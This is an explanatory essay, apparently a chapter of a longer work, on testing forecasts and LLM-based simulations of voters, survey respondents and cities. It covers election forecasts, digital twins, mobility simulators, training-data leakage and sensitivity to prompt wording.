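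Their argument shows that one-sided errors are not enough to infer lying, though they accept that lying occurs. It is harder to believe that selection explains the whole rail record. The average rail forecast was about twice the actual traffic. For selection alone to produce that, honest forecasters would have had to overshoot that far by accident on the chosen lines, and forecasts for many rejected lines would have had to be far too low. Competition for money doesn't show whether lying or selection is responsible, because it strengthens both the motive to exaggerate and the selection effect.

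An official can correct for a known record of forecast errors, whatever caused them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend *reference class forecasting*, in which the planner finds a group of similar past projects, works out how far their forecasts missed, and places the new project within that range. For a metro with a forecast of 100,000 passengers a day, correcting by the rail record gives an estimate of about 49,000, and the range within one standard deviation of that is about 20,000 to 77,000. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same correction to every project leaves their ranking unchanged, so the government chooses the same projects but budgets for them more realistically.

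### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. They can help bring it about, as with the highway forecasts that came true because the agency built the roads, or they can prevent it. If planners forecast a traffic jam on a bridge by 2030 and the city responds with a frequent bus service, the jam may never form. The forecast will then look badly wrong, even though it helped the city prevent the jam.

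An operator's response to low traffic can also widen a forecast error. The South Bay Expressway, a private toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before the recession. When traffic fell short, the operator raised the tolls, which drove more drivers away, and the operator went bankrupt in 2010. The regional government bought the road and cut the tolls. The gap between forecast and actual traffic in those years was partly due to the operator's pricing.

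Policies are not always carried out as the forecast assumed. The usual remedy is to record the assumptions, such as the toll and the bus service, and rerun the model with what was actually done before scoring it. This doesn't work if the policy is dropped because of the forecast. If a simulation predicts that a rent rule would cause evictions and the council drops the rule, no one will see whether the simulation was right. The record of tested policy forecasts therefore leans towards policies whose simulations looked good, as the record of railway forecasts does.

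### Simulated voters and real elections

Elections are a similar test for simulated populations, with a fixed date and a public count. If a forecast is made before the vote, the result can't have leaked into the training data. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that these simulations are not polls, because a poll collects new information about what people think, while a simulation is a model that rearranges information it already has.

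Aaru, a start-up, made the best-known early attempt. It used census and other data to create thousands of simulated voters with hundreds of traits each, fed them news that such people might read, and asked how they would vote. Semafor's *No people, no problem* reports that in September 2024 Aaru projected that Kamala Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points. Donald Trump won it by about 1.5 points.

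The company's final odds appeared the day before the election. Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, listed them for the seven swing states:

| State | Aaru's favourite | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% |
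| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% |

Trump won all seven states, and Aaru called three of them correctly. Counting correct calls is a crude way to grade odds, and the Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the result, which is 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Aaru's odds score 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The seven states tend to swing together, though, so they amount to little more than one test.

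Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that co-founder Cameron Fink afterwards argued that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the forecast was within the margin of error. Well-known human forecasters had also put Harris narrowly ahead. Fink has a point about Pennsylvania, but no result could be strong evidence that odds so close to even were accurate, so the forecast does not support the further claim that AI polling was more accurate than traditional polling. Aaru now claims on its website to be more accurate than any survey.

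*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated South Korea's 2025 presidential election after the event and appeared about a year after the vote. It reports that simulated voters picked the right winner, Lee Jae-myung, but gave him 61.3% of the vote instead of 49.4%. The 95% confidence interval, 59.9% to 62.7%, was narrow because it came from resampling the simulated voters, which measures variation from the draw but misses any error the voters share. In a rerun of the 2017 election, a third-party candidate who had won 21.4% of the vote received 0.9%.

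To forecast the US midterm elections of November 2026, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues treated the 10-point gap as evidence of a leftward bias. According to International Business Times' *Election Polls Got The Midterm Winner Right* (2026), a preliminary estimate put the real margin at about 13 points. By that estimate, the simulation missed by 5.7 points and the polls by 4.3, so comparing the simulation with the polls instead of the result overstated its error.

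The added biographies and news moved the estimate towards the Democrats, which was the right direction in 2026. That may have been luck, because a constant drift to the left will look like an improvement in any year when Democrats do well. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more detail a language model wrote into the simulated voters, the further left they voted, until every state went Democratic in the simulated 2024 race.

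A second test in 2026 erred the other way. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the survey firm Verasight reports drawing 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive Senate races and freezing the forecasts five weeks before the vote. It compared them with preliminary returns using the root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss that gives large misses more weight.

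| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Subtracting the average lean from each set leaves errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points. The simulation's disadvantage therefore comes partly from a uniform lean and partly from capturing the differences between states less accurately. The lean may come from Verasight's decision to match its simulated population to the 2024 result, which carries the same risk as the Danish forecasters' reliance on the 1970s. The errors were largest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, the groups for which the last election is the least reliable guide.

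Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people. It published the report 15 days after the election, so readers have to trust its account of when it froze the forecasts. Jonaitis and colleagues made their estimate during the campaign, for a journal issue that *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) announced on 15 October. The day before New York's congressional primaries in June 2026, *Predicting Political Outcomes* (dbarkhuff, 2026) presented seven contests as the first public test of "Synthetic Polling" by the company Civly. Of these five efforts, Aaru's is the only clear case of precise numbers that appeared in the news before the vote and can be compared with a known result.

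An official who wants to apply reference class forecasting to a simulated population therefore has very few past cases, and nearly all of them are elections. Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for simulation, because language models are trained on so much text about them. In the American forecasts, each simulated voter also answered alone. A good score would have been little evidence that a simulation works when agents persuade or trade with one another, and no evidence that it can predict the effect of a new rule.

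Political scientists who use ordinary statistics already publish forecasts that outsiders can check. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King put their data, methods and probabilities for every House and Senate seat in the 2026 election online and promised to report how the forecasts performed. They explain that a single race cannot prove a probability wrong, so readers have to take all the races with a 10% chance of a Republican win and see whether Republicans win about a tenth of them. The 435 House districts in each election are enough for that check, but Aaru's seven swing states were too few.

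## Comparing simulated people with real people

Elections are too rare to test simulated people thoroughly, but researchers can at any time give the same survey or experiment to real people and to the LLM agents simulating them. Agents do best at reproducing one person's survey answers. Reproducing the effect of an experiment is harder, and reproducing how a whole city moves or responds to a new rule is harder still.

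### One person's answers

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, roughly matched to the population on traits such as age, race, region and education. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. They also completed a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

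To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers scored each agent relative to its participant's consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent got right / share of answers the person repeated two weeks later

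The agents matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. The agents' score is the ratio of the two, 0.85. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on this scale. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, 0.14 less than agents given a two-hour interview with that person.

Scores can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Her answers on two occasions would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agent that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.9 / 0.82). If all the participants behaved like her, the agents scored about 76% of the maximum.

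In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the simulation with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. Accuracy was 69.4% with the interview alone and about three points higher when the prompt also included the person's answers to other survey questions. Removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy would probably be lower on a subject the interviews didn't cover, such as a proposed parking charge. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

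A simulation of one person is often called a digital twin. Twins match the person much less closely when they have less information. Peng and colleagues reported in 2026 that twins built from demographic facts resemble a generic language model more than they resemble the person. Park and colleagues found the same in a test on 200 participants. The demographic twin gave the same answer as a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, the twin matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

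Personality scores and choices in economic games were harder to predict. Personality scores ran from 1 to 5, and the demographic twins missed by 0.65 on average, the same error as predicting the average score for everybody. The twins built from the most information cut the error to 0.47, while participants' own scores differed by 0.30 when they retook the test. In the economic games, where choices run from 0 to 1, every kind of twin missed by 0.27 to 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. The twins leaned towards whatever earned the most money, and extra information about the person did not change that. This matters for policy because the effect of a fare or a tax also depends on what people do with their money.

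### A crowd with too little variety

Agents can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population. If 70% of residents support a bus lane and every agent supports it, the agents are right about 70% of the residents, but the simulated town is unanimous. Park and colleagues compared the simulated population with the real one on several population-level measures.

| Measure | Agents with demographic facts only | Agents with interview and survey answers | Real participants |
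|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The simulated people held more uniform and more predictable opinions than the real ones. Richer information closed about half the gap. A planner looking for conservatives who would support more flats near a station may find too few, because simulated conservatives depart from their side's usual views less often than real ones do. An agent society that starts from such a population is more sorted by ideology than the real one, even before the agents exchange any messages.

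Officials often need only the answers of groups, which simpler methods can also predict well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated and real results to match. If 60% of simulated pensioners support a measure and 55% of real ones do, the distance is 0.05. On questions held out from training, the simulation's average distance was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure.

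The simulation was better than the national figure, but by only about one respondent in a hundred. It had a clearer advantage in predicting the direction of differences between groups, which it got right 84% of the time, against 77% for the statistical model. The held-out questions came from survey families included in the simulation's training data. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the simulation with only a few examples in its prompt, scoring 0.033 against 0.047 (lower is better).

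### Effects in experiments

An experiment resembles a policy question more closely than a survey does, because both concern what changes when people face one situation instead of another. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such a sample would respond to each version of an experiment's material, and used the difference in responses as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real ones at 0.85, as well as or better than the forecasts of human experts and laypeople. The journal version, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

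Results depend on the language model. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4 matched a group of 119 human experts, but GPT-3.5 did not.

As with the Kansas City backcast, a high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. If a simulation made every effect five times too large, policymakers could still use it to choose the best of three recycling leaflets, but not to judge whether any of them would have enough effect to justify printing it.

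Park and colleagues measured both the correlation and the size of effects, expressing each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. In the 2024 version, the effects among interview-based agents correlated with those among participants at 0.98. But there were only five experiments, and one had an effect of 9.45, more than ten times the next largest. Without it, the correlation for the other four is about 0.75. In the revision, the largest real effect is 0.90, and the correlation is 0.92 for the agents with the most information.

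Those agents still overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and agents given only demographic facts overstated them by a factor of 8.2. A researcher who relied on such predictions would plan experiments that are far too small. A study needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. If a simulation overstated that effect by a factor of 4.9, as 0.98, the researcher would plan for only 17 people in each group.

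Part of the inflation in d comes from the agents' answers varying too little, since d is calculated by dividing by the spread. If the experiments resemble the survey, where the agents' answers had 70% of the real spread, this would inflate d by a factor of only 1.4, so it can't be the main cause. Dividing every prediction by five would not solve the problem, because the size of the error varies. In the 2024 version, the interview-based agents overstated one effect by a third and another ninefold, and nobody could have known in advance which effect they would overstate more.

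According to *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, simulated participants can sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable. A more modest use of simulation is to choose which options to test on real people. A city with ten draft letters about unpaid taxes could simulate the responses to all ten, then try the three most promising on real households to measure the size of the effect.

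Each person answers alone in the survey experiments and the American election forecasts. The evidence is much weaker when agents have to react to one another, as in Zheng and colleagues' group experiments.

### Simulated cities

City simulators put many such agents on a map and let them move about. Piao and colleagues released AgentSociety in 2025, and *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) gives its scale as over 10,000 agents. Each agent has needs, such as hunger and rest, that change through the day. The language model plans what to do next and picks a type of place and how far to look. A formula then draws the destination, giving each candidate a weight of

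w = ρ / d²

where ρ is the density of suitable places at that distance and d is the distance. This is the gravity model of the old highway studies with an exponent of 2.

AgentSociety's developers used it to run four experiments, on political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane, and reported that the outcomes agreed with real-world results. Other papers have cited the basic-income experiment as a precedent for simulating how people judge policies, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates Canadians' views of their government's AI strategy. Some of these outcomes are easy to get roughly right. Anyone would expect people to travel less during a hurricane, so the hurricane experiment is strong evidence only if the size and timing of the simulated drop in travel match the records.

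Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, tested whether simulated agents move like real people on ordinary days. They used a week of GPS traces and travel diaries from 3,337 residents of Greater Paris and ten days of phone locations from 58,502 people in Shanghai. They gave about 500 agents in each city home and work locations taken from real people, then compared the agents' movements with the records. In Shanghai they also compared two groups of 500 real people with each other to see how much samples differ by chance.

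The comparison used the Wasserstein distance. For trip lengths, this is the average gap between simulated and real trips after sorting equal numbers of each from shortest to longest and pairing them in order. The gap between AgentSociety's trips and real trips was 8.7 km in Shanghai and 14.8 km in Paris. The gap between the two real samples in Shanghai was 0.5 km.

Santos and colleagues traced part of the problem to a fault in AgentSociety, which could send a hungry agent anywhere on the map, even to a place across the city that served no food. The original program did not record which places agents visited, so nobody could have found the fault from its output. They also tested *CitySim*, which extends AgentSociety with beliefs, hobbies and long-term goals. Its code is not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description and corrected the fault. Trips became more realistic, but the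 agents now spent far too long in one place. Santos and colleagues attribute this to longer decision times and longer stays at home, and link both to the more elaborate prompts. The rebuilt version may also differ from the original in important ways.

The same researchers then built their own simulator, described in *CityBehavEx* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026). A language model writes a pool of sample diaries, and a small trained model scores how well each diary suits each type of agent. Rules from research on human movement decide when an agent tries a new place and when it returns to a familiar one. Simulating a week with 500 agents takes about two and a half minutes, compared with more than three days for either of the other simulators. The table shows the errors in Shanghai.

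| Distance from the real sample | AgentSociety | CitySim (rebuilt) | CityBehavEx | Second real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 9.3 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Time spent in one place (hours) | 4.8 | 36.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Visit frequency | 12.3 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 2.1 |

Santos and colleagues also compared flows between districts by measuring the share of trips that two sets of flows have in common. With cells of about five square kilometres, AgentSociety shared 13.5% of its flows with the real sample and CitySim shared 5.4%. Two samples of real people shared only 29.7%, because 500 people are too few to cover the flows across Shanghai. Both simulators still matched the real sample much less closely than a second group of real people did.

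CityBehavEx's lead over the others comes partly from calibration. By default, it draws the distance between home and work from a distribution that the researchers estimated from the same datasets they tested it on. Agents in Paris took the car for 58% of their trips, compared with 37% for real residents, and how people travel is the outcome a transport planner would care about most. A test of a congestion charge on this population would start with far too many drivers. In a Japanese dataset that includes 15 days of disaster, the error in trip length was 7.0 km, compared with 0.2 km between two halves of the real population. The 7.0 km error also covers 60 ordinary days, so it does not measure how well the simulator handled the disaster.

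None of this tests a full society. Santos and colleagues switched off AgentSociety's social module because the program does not generate a social network by itself, so the agents had no friends to influence them.

### Calibrating agents with words

*CitySim* tested 1,000 agents in Tokyo and reported a close match with Japan's national time-use survey. It also used a language model to compare agents' daily routines and pick the more human-like ones. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) used a similar method, with scores from 1 to 5, and gave CitySim 4.23 for mobility and AgentSociety 3.88. Both scores are fairly high, even though the simulators' movements were far from the records in Paris and Shanghai. The judge read descriptions of what agents did, and a day can seem believable in a description even if the distances are unrealistic, such as a lunch 15 km from the office.

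CityReal, the successor to CitySim, takes calibration much further. One language model compares the simulated city's statistics with the real ones and proposes a change for a group of agents, such as a stronger preference for walking. Another model writes this tendency into those agents' prompts, and a new run shows whether the match improved. This repeats for up to 20 rounds on 500 agents, and the program then copies the resulting instructions to the most similar agents in a population of 3,000. Penalties discourage instructions that make agents too similar or keep interrupting their days with emergencies.

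With these instructions, the simulated mix of walking, driving and public transport almost matched the Tokyo survey. Without them, the language model's divergence from the survey was 0.058, where 0 is a perfect match, and with them it was 0.0021. The search used this mix as one of its targets, so the close match is calibration, not validation.

Bougie and colleagues reuse the same instructions when they simulate a changed situation, which can distort a policy test just as location-specific constants do. If the search made young office workers prefer trains, they will still prefer them when simulated rail fares double. The team's example compared a cloudy day with a rainy one in the Shibuya district. Rain moved agents indoors, as expected, but the researchers did not compare the size of the shift with that on a real rainy day.

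Predicting well-being was a more independent test. Agents with the profiles of real survey respondents lived through three simulated weeks and then filled in the same questionnaire, which sorts people into five levels of well-being. Predictions were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a method finds the members of every level with few false matches. CityReal scored 0.43, CitySim 0.38, and a conventional machine-learning model 0.45. The conventional model had the advantage of records of people's real activities and locations, and its lead over CityReal is smaller than the variation between runs. Still, an agency that already holds such records would have gained no accuracy by running the three-week simulation.

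### Responses to a real policy

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) attempted the most difficult comparison, between simulated behavior and what a population did under real rules. They simulated the response to COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates, using ten invented residents to represent the whole population. For each date, they gave the language model a resident's profile and an index of how strict the restrictions were, and the model returned the probability that the resident would do each of six things, such as go to work or use public transport.

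The researchers averaged the ten answers and converted them into the units of Google's mobility reports, which give the percentage change from normal in visits to each type of place. For this conversion, they fitted one slope and one constant per category on data from April 2020 to March 2021. They used the next six months for validation and tested the result on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. They compared this method with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, using past restrictions and the calendar as inputs.

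| Category | Error of gradient boosting | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report a 20.7% improvement in average error over the statistical model. All of it comes from workplaces, where the statistical model was off by 70 points. Without that category, the simulation's average error is 29.4 and the statistical model's is 24.9, so the simulation is 18% worse. An error of 70 points suggests that something was wrong with the statistical model, in which case beating it means little. The researchers also list a simpler baseline, in which each day repeats the day before, but they give no score for it, and LUISA's trouble with the unaltered population map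 shows why that score matters.

Koaik and colleagues then varied the restrictions for one day in April 2020. As the strictness index rose from 60 to 90 to 100, the share of people staying at home rose from 73% to 93% to 95%. Like the Utah team's policy tests of UrbanSim, this test shows that the simulation responds in the right direction, but Koaik and colleagues say it does not establish causal effects.

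### When the language model has read the history

Training-data leakage is a deeper problem with the pandemic test. The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which Google released more than three years after the test period began. Its training text almost certainly included accounts of the pandemic, and each prompt gave the date. Koaik and colleagues kept their test data apart from the data they used to fit the slopes and constants, but this could not prevent the language model from learning the outcome during its own training.

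In a land-change model, a reviewer can usually find out whether the modeller supplied information from the end date. This is harder in a language model, where such information is spread over billions of parameters. The training data may have included specific facts, such as that offices in the Emirates were busy again by late 2021, or general conclusions that researchers reached only afterwards, such as which kinds of work stayed at home. Either would improve a backcast but would not be available for a new disease or rule.

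A backcast by such a model is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Suppose a simulated city reproduces the drop in traffic after London introduced its congestion charge in 2003. The agents may have weighed the charge against the bus fare, or the language model may have generated agents who drove less because its training data included the fall in traffic. The backcast would be the same either way, but the forecasts for a town that has never had a charge would differ. *SocietyBench* disguises names and dates to make recall harder, but a well-known event can remain recognisable from its details.

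One quick check is to ask the language model for the outcome directly. If the model already has this information, the backcast tests nothing. A wrong answer is mildly reassuring, although the information may still influence the agents even when the model doesn't give it in a direct answer.

Better remedies ensure that the outcome was not in the training text. The simplest is to test only on events that happened after the model's training ended, as the forecasts of the 2026 elections did. However, such events are few, the researcher may have to wait for them, and a simulation that can search the web can look up the outcome. The next generation of language models will also be trained on news reports of these events, so researchers need new events to test each new model.

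Unpublished experiments supply many more test cases at once. GPT-4's training ended before many of the archive's 70 studies were published. For the unpublished studies that could not have been in the training text, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90, slightly higher than for the archive as a whole. This is the best evidence so far that such predictions do not depend on recall. But unpublished experiments often resemble published ones, so they test whether a model can extend familiar findings to similar cases, not whether it can predict the effects of a rule with no precedent. The archive is also no longer a clean test for newer models, because the results have now been published.

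In one of their five experiments, Park and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study, which reported that dehumanising people increases violence against them for gain. The new participants showed almost no effect (d = 0.04), but agents given only demographic facts showed a clear effect in the published direction, as did agents given a short self-description. The language model may have recalled the published result, or it may simply predict that dehumanisation matters. Agents that were also given the interviews showed no significant effect, like the participants.

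The third remedy is to train a language model only on text written before a chosen date, such as 2002, and have it simulate the London charge. In principle, this would restore the kind of backcast that urban modellers use, for any past event. Dating the text is difficult because people edit web pages and publishers add new introductions to old books, and a few later sentences could reveal the outcome. There is also much less text from before 2002, so the model would probably be less capable, and a poor score could reflect that weakness instead of a flaw in the simulated city. A good score would apply only to the model trained on older text, and a planning agency would still have to show that a simulation running on a current model behaves the same way.

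## Changing the inputs, the wording and the underlying model

Researchers can test a simulation without new real-world data by changing one part of it, such as a growth forecast, the layout of a prompt or the language model, and running it again to see whether the conclusion holds. A robustness audit is a planned set of such changes. Urban modellers began with the inputs, because both the growth forecast and the estimated weights in a model like UrbanSim can be wrong.

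### Errors that build up and errors that fade

Pradhan and Kockelman (2002), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Land Use-Transport Models*, ran UrbanSim for Eugene-Springfield from 1980 to 1995 and gave each of four inputs three values:

- the growth rate of population and jobs, at half, one and one and a half times the usual figure
- the share of households and jobs that look for a new location each year, at 10%, 20% and 30%
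- the weight on access when households and firms choose a location, at a low, middle and high point of its statistical estimate
- the weight on nearby jobs in the equation for land prices, at the same three points

Trying every combination took 81 runs. In 1985 the moving rate had a small but detectable effect on land prices and on how full buildings were, but by 1995 Pradhan and Kockelman could no longer detect it. The growth rate still strongly affected every output, because growth errors accumulate. A city of 100,000 that grows by 3% a year instead of 2% has 1,000 more people after one year and about 21,000 more after fifteen.

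The spread between the 81 runs widened in the first simulated years and then narrowed. Pradhan and Kockelman think that households, firms and builders gradually adjusted to the changed inputs. But some of the narrowing occurred only because the city centre and an urban residential zone were nearly full by the later years, so their occupancy figures could hardly vary.

A narrow spread also doesn't guarantee accuracy. For six outputs, Pradhan and Kockelman list the highest and lowest predictions for 1994 beside the observed figure, and all six observed figures fall outside the range. For example, the predicted share of developed space in use ranged from 86% to 98%, but the real share was 59%. For the other five outputs, the average prediction was within about 12% of the observed figure, which is respectable, but the ranges were too narrow to cover even those errors. Pradhan and Kockelman acknowledge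 that their method cannot measure how far a forecast will be from the actual outcome.

They also ran a newer version of UrbanSim ten times, changing only the random draws. The results differed much less than when they changed the inputs, so an analyst who only reruns a model with new random numbers sees the smaller part of the uncertainty.

Zhao and Kockelman followed errors through the four steps of a travel model, in a study that Pradhan and Kockelman later built on. The errors grew over the first three steps, but the last step, which assigns trips to roads, brought them back to about their original size. Congestion is a likely reason, since extra traffic on one road pushes drivers onto others. Which input matters most depends on the model. *Propagation of uncertainty in transportation land use models* describes 200 scenarios for Austin, Texas, in which the results were most sensitive to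 an exponent in the formula for how traffic slows a road.

### Weighting runs by their fit to the past

All 81 runs counted equally, although some combinations of inputs must have matched Eugene's history better than others. Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2007) adapted UrbanSim to use Bayesian melding, a statistical method that weights each run by how well it matches the past.

1. The modeller writes down a range of plausible values for each uncertain input, with a probability for each value.
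2. The computer draws many sets of inputs from these ranges.
3. It runs the model once or more for each set, from a past year to a later year with known data.
4. It gives each run a weight according to how well the run matches those data.
5. It continues the runs into the future and combines them by weight, adding the error that remained in step 4. The middle 90% of the result is a 90% interval.
6. The modeller checks the intervals against data that played no part in the weighting. About nine in ten of the 90% intervals should contain the true figure.

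In a simplified version with one known figure, the weight of a run is proportional to

exp(−(observed − simulated)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the typical size of the model's error. Suppose a district had 5,000 households in 2005, σ is 200, and three runs gave 5,000, 5,200 and 5,600. Their weights are about 62%, 37% and 1%. If the runs go on to predict 6,000, 6,600 and 7,500 households for 2020, the plain average is 6,700 but the weighted average is about 6,200.

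Ševčíková and colleagues tested Bayesian melding on the number of households in each traffic zone of Eugene-Springfield, comparing it with the simpler approach of running UrbanSim many times with the same inputs. The repeated runs gave intervals that were too narrow, because they measured only the random variation between runs and not how far the model was from the real city. Melding measures both, and its intervals contained the true figures about as often as they should.

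*Uncertain benefits* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2011) then applied the method to a dispute in Seattle. An earthquake in 2001 had damaged the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated waterfront highway that carried about 110,000 cars a day. In 2009 officials agreed to replace it with a tunnel for about $4.25 billion. Critics of a cheaper plan to rely on surface streets and transit feared it would cause traffic jams. The team simulated two futures. In one, a replacement carried as much traffic as the viaduct. In the other, the city removed the viaduct in 2010 and did nothing to compensate, a deliberately unrealistic worst case.

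The team forecast commuting times for 2020 on 22 routes. On the 14 routes that did not use the viaduct, the forecasts for the two futures overlapped heavily. On the eight that did, the middle forecast was always longer without the viaduct, by six minutes on average, but every 95% interval for the difference included zero. The University of Washington's *Razing Seattle's viaduct doesn't guarantee nightmare commutes, model says* (2011) put the reassuring half of this result in its headline. But commutes could still get longer even when the interval includes zero. If the interval for a route ran from 4 minutes shorter to 16 minutes longer, an extra 12 minutes would be as likely as no extra time. The state's own study had forecast that a trip through the city would take about 10 minutes longer under the cheaper plan than with a new elevated road, but gave no range.

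The team weighted the runs using land-use data from 2000 and 2005 and travel times from 2005, all from years when the viaduct was open. The weighting could therefore favour runs that reproduced Seattle with the viaduct, but not runs that responded correctly to its removal. The same gap in testing let the invented model of the bridge and the hospital pass its backcast.

Melding is still much better than comparing one run with the policy and one without. Ševčíková and Nichols, in *Land use uncertainty in transportation forecast*, later extended the method to a detailed travel model of the Seattle region and found that, in many cases, comparing single forecasts of two scenarios would have led to very different conclusions.

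### The same persona in a different layout

A prompt is an input too, but a modeller can't easily specify a range of plausible values for it. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a few alternative prompts in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about trust. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

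The researchers told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and adapt its strategy. They wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the paragraph. For DeepSeek V3.2, the same change shifted the cooperation rate by about one point.

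*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a fuller analysis five months later. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a gap of 75.2 percentage points. The table shows the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions of each feature, in percentage points. Brackets mark gaps that chance could explain.

| Feature changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
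|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

DeepSeek's layout gap is now 7.7 points instead of about one, perhaps because it is the largest gap among all three layouts. It is still a tenth of Claude Haiku's. A team that audited its simulation on DeepSeek alone would have concluded that layout hardly matters.

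The versions differ in wording as well as layout. The paragraph describes the agent as a strategic participant, while the list consists of commands, one of which is to stay strategic and competitive. A few changed words may therefore account for some of the gap. Simulations that use either version are still in doubt, because few researchers would have expected the choice to matter.

The change from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two agents played each other, but by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed rules, such as one that always cooperates. Claude Haiku and Gemini also reacted more strongly when they played a copy of themselves, but DeepSeek reacted less. In a repeated game, one defection can provoke another, so a small difference in the first rounds can spread through the rest. Testing GPT-5.2 agents one at a time would have missed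 most of the effect.

### Changes to the design and changes to the wording

Ye and colleagues distinguish design changes from wording changes. A design change alters the simulated system, such as its network, its rules about who can see what, or the language model behind the agents. A wording change alters only how the prompt presents that system, such as the order of instructions or the layout of a persona.

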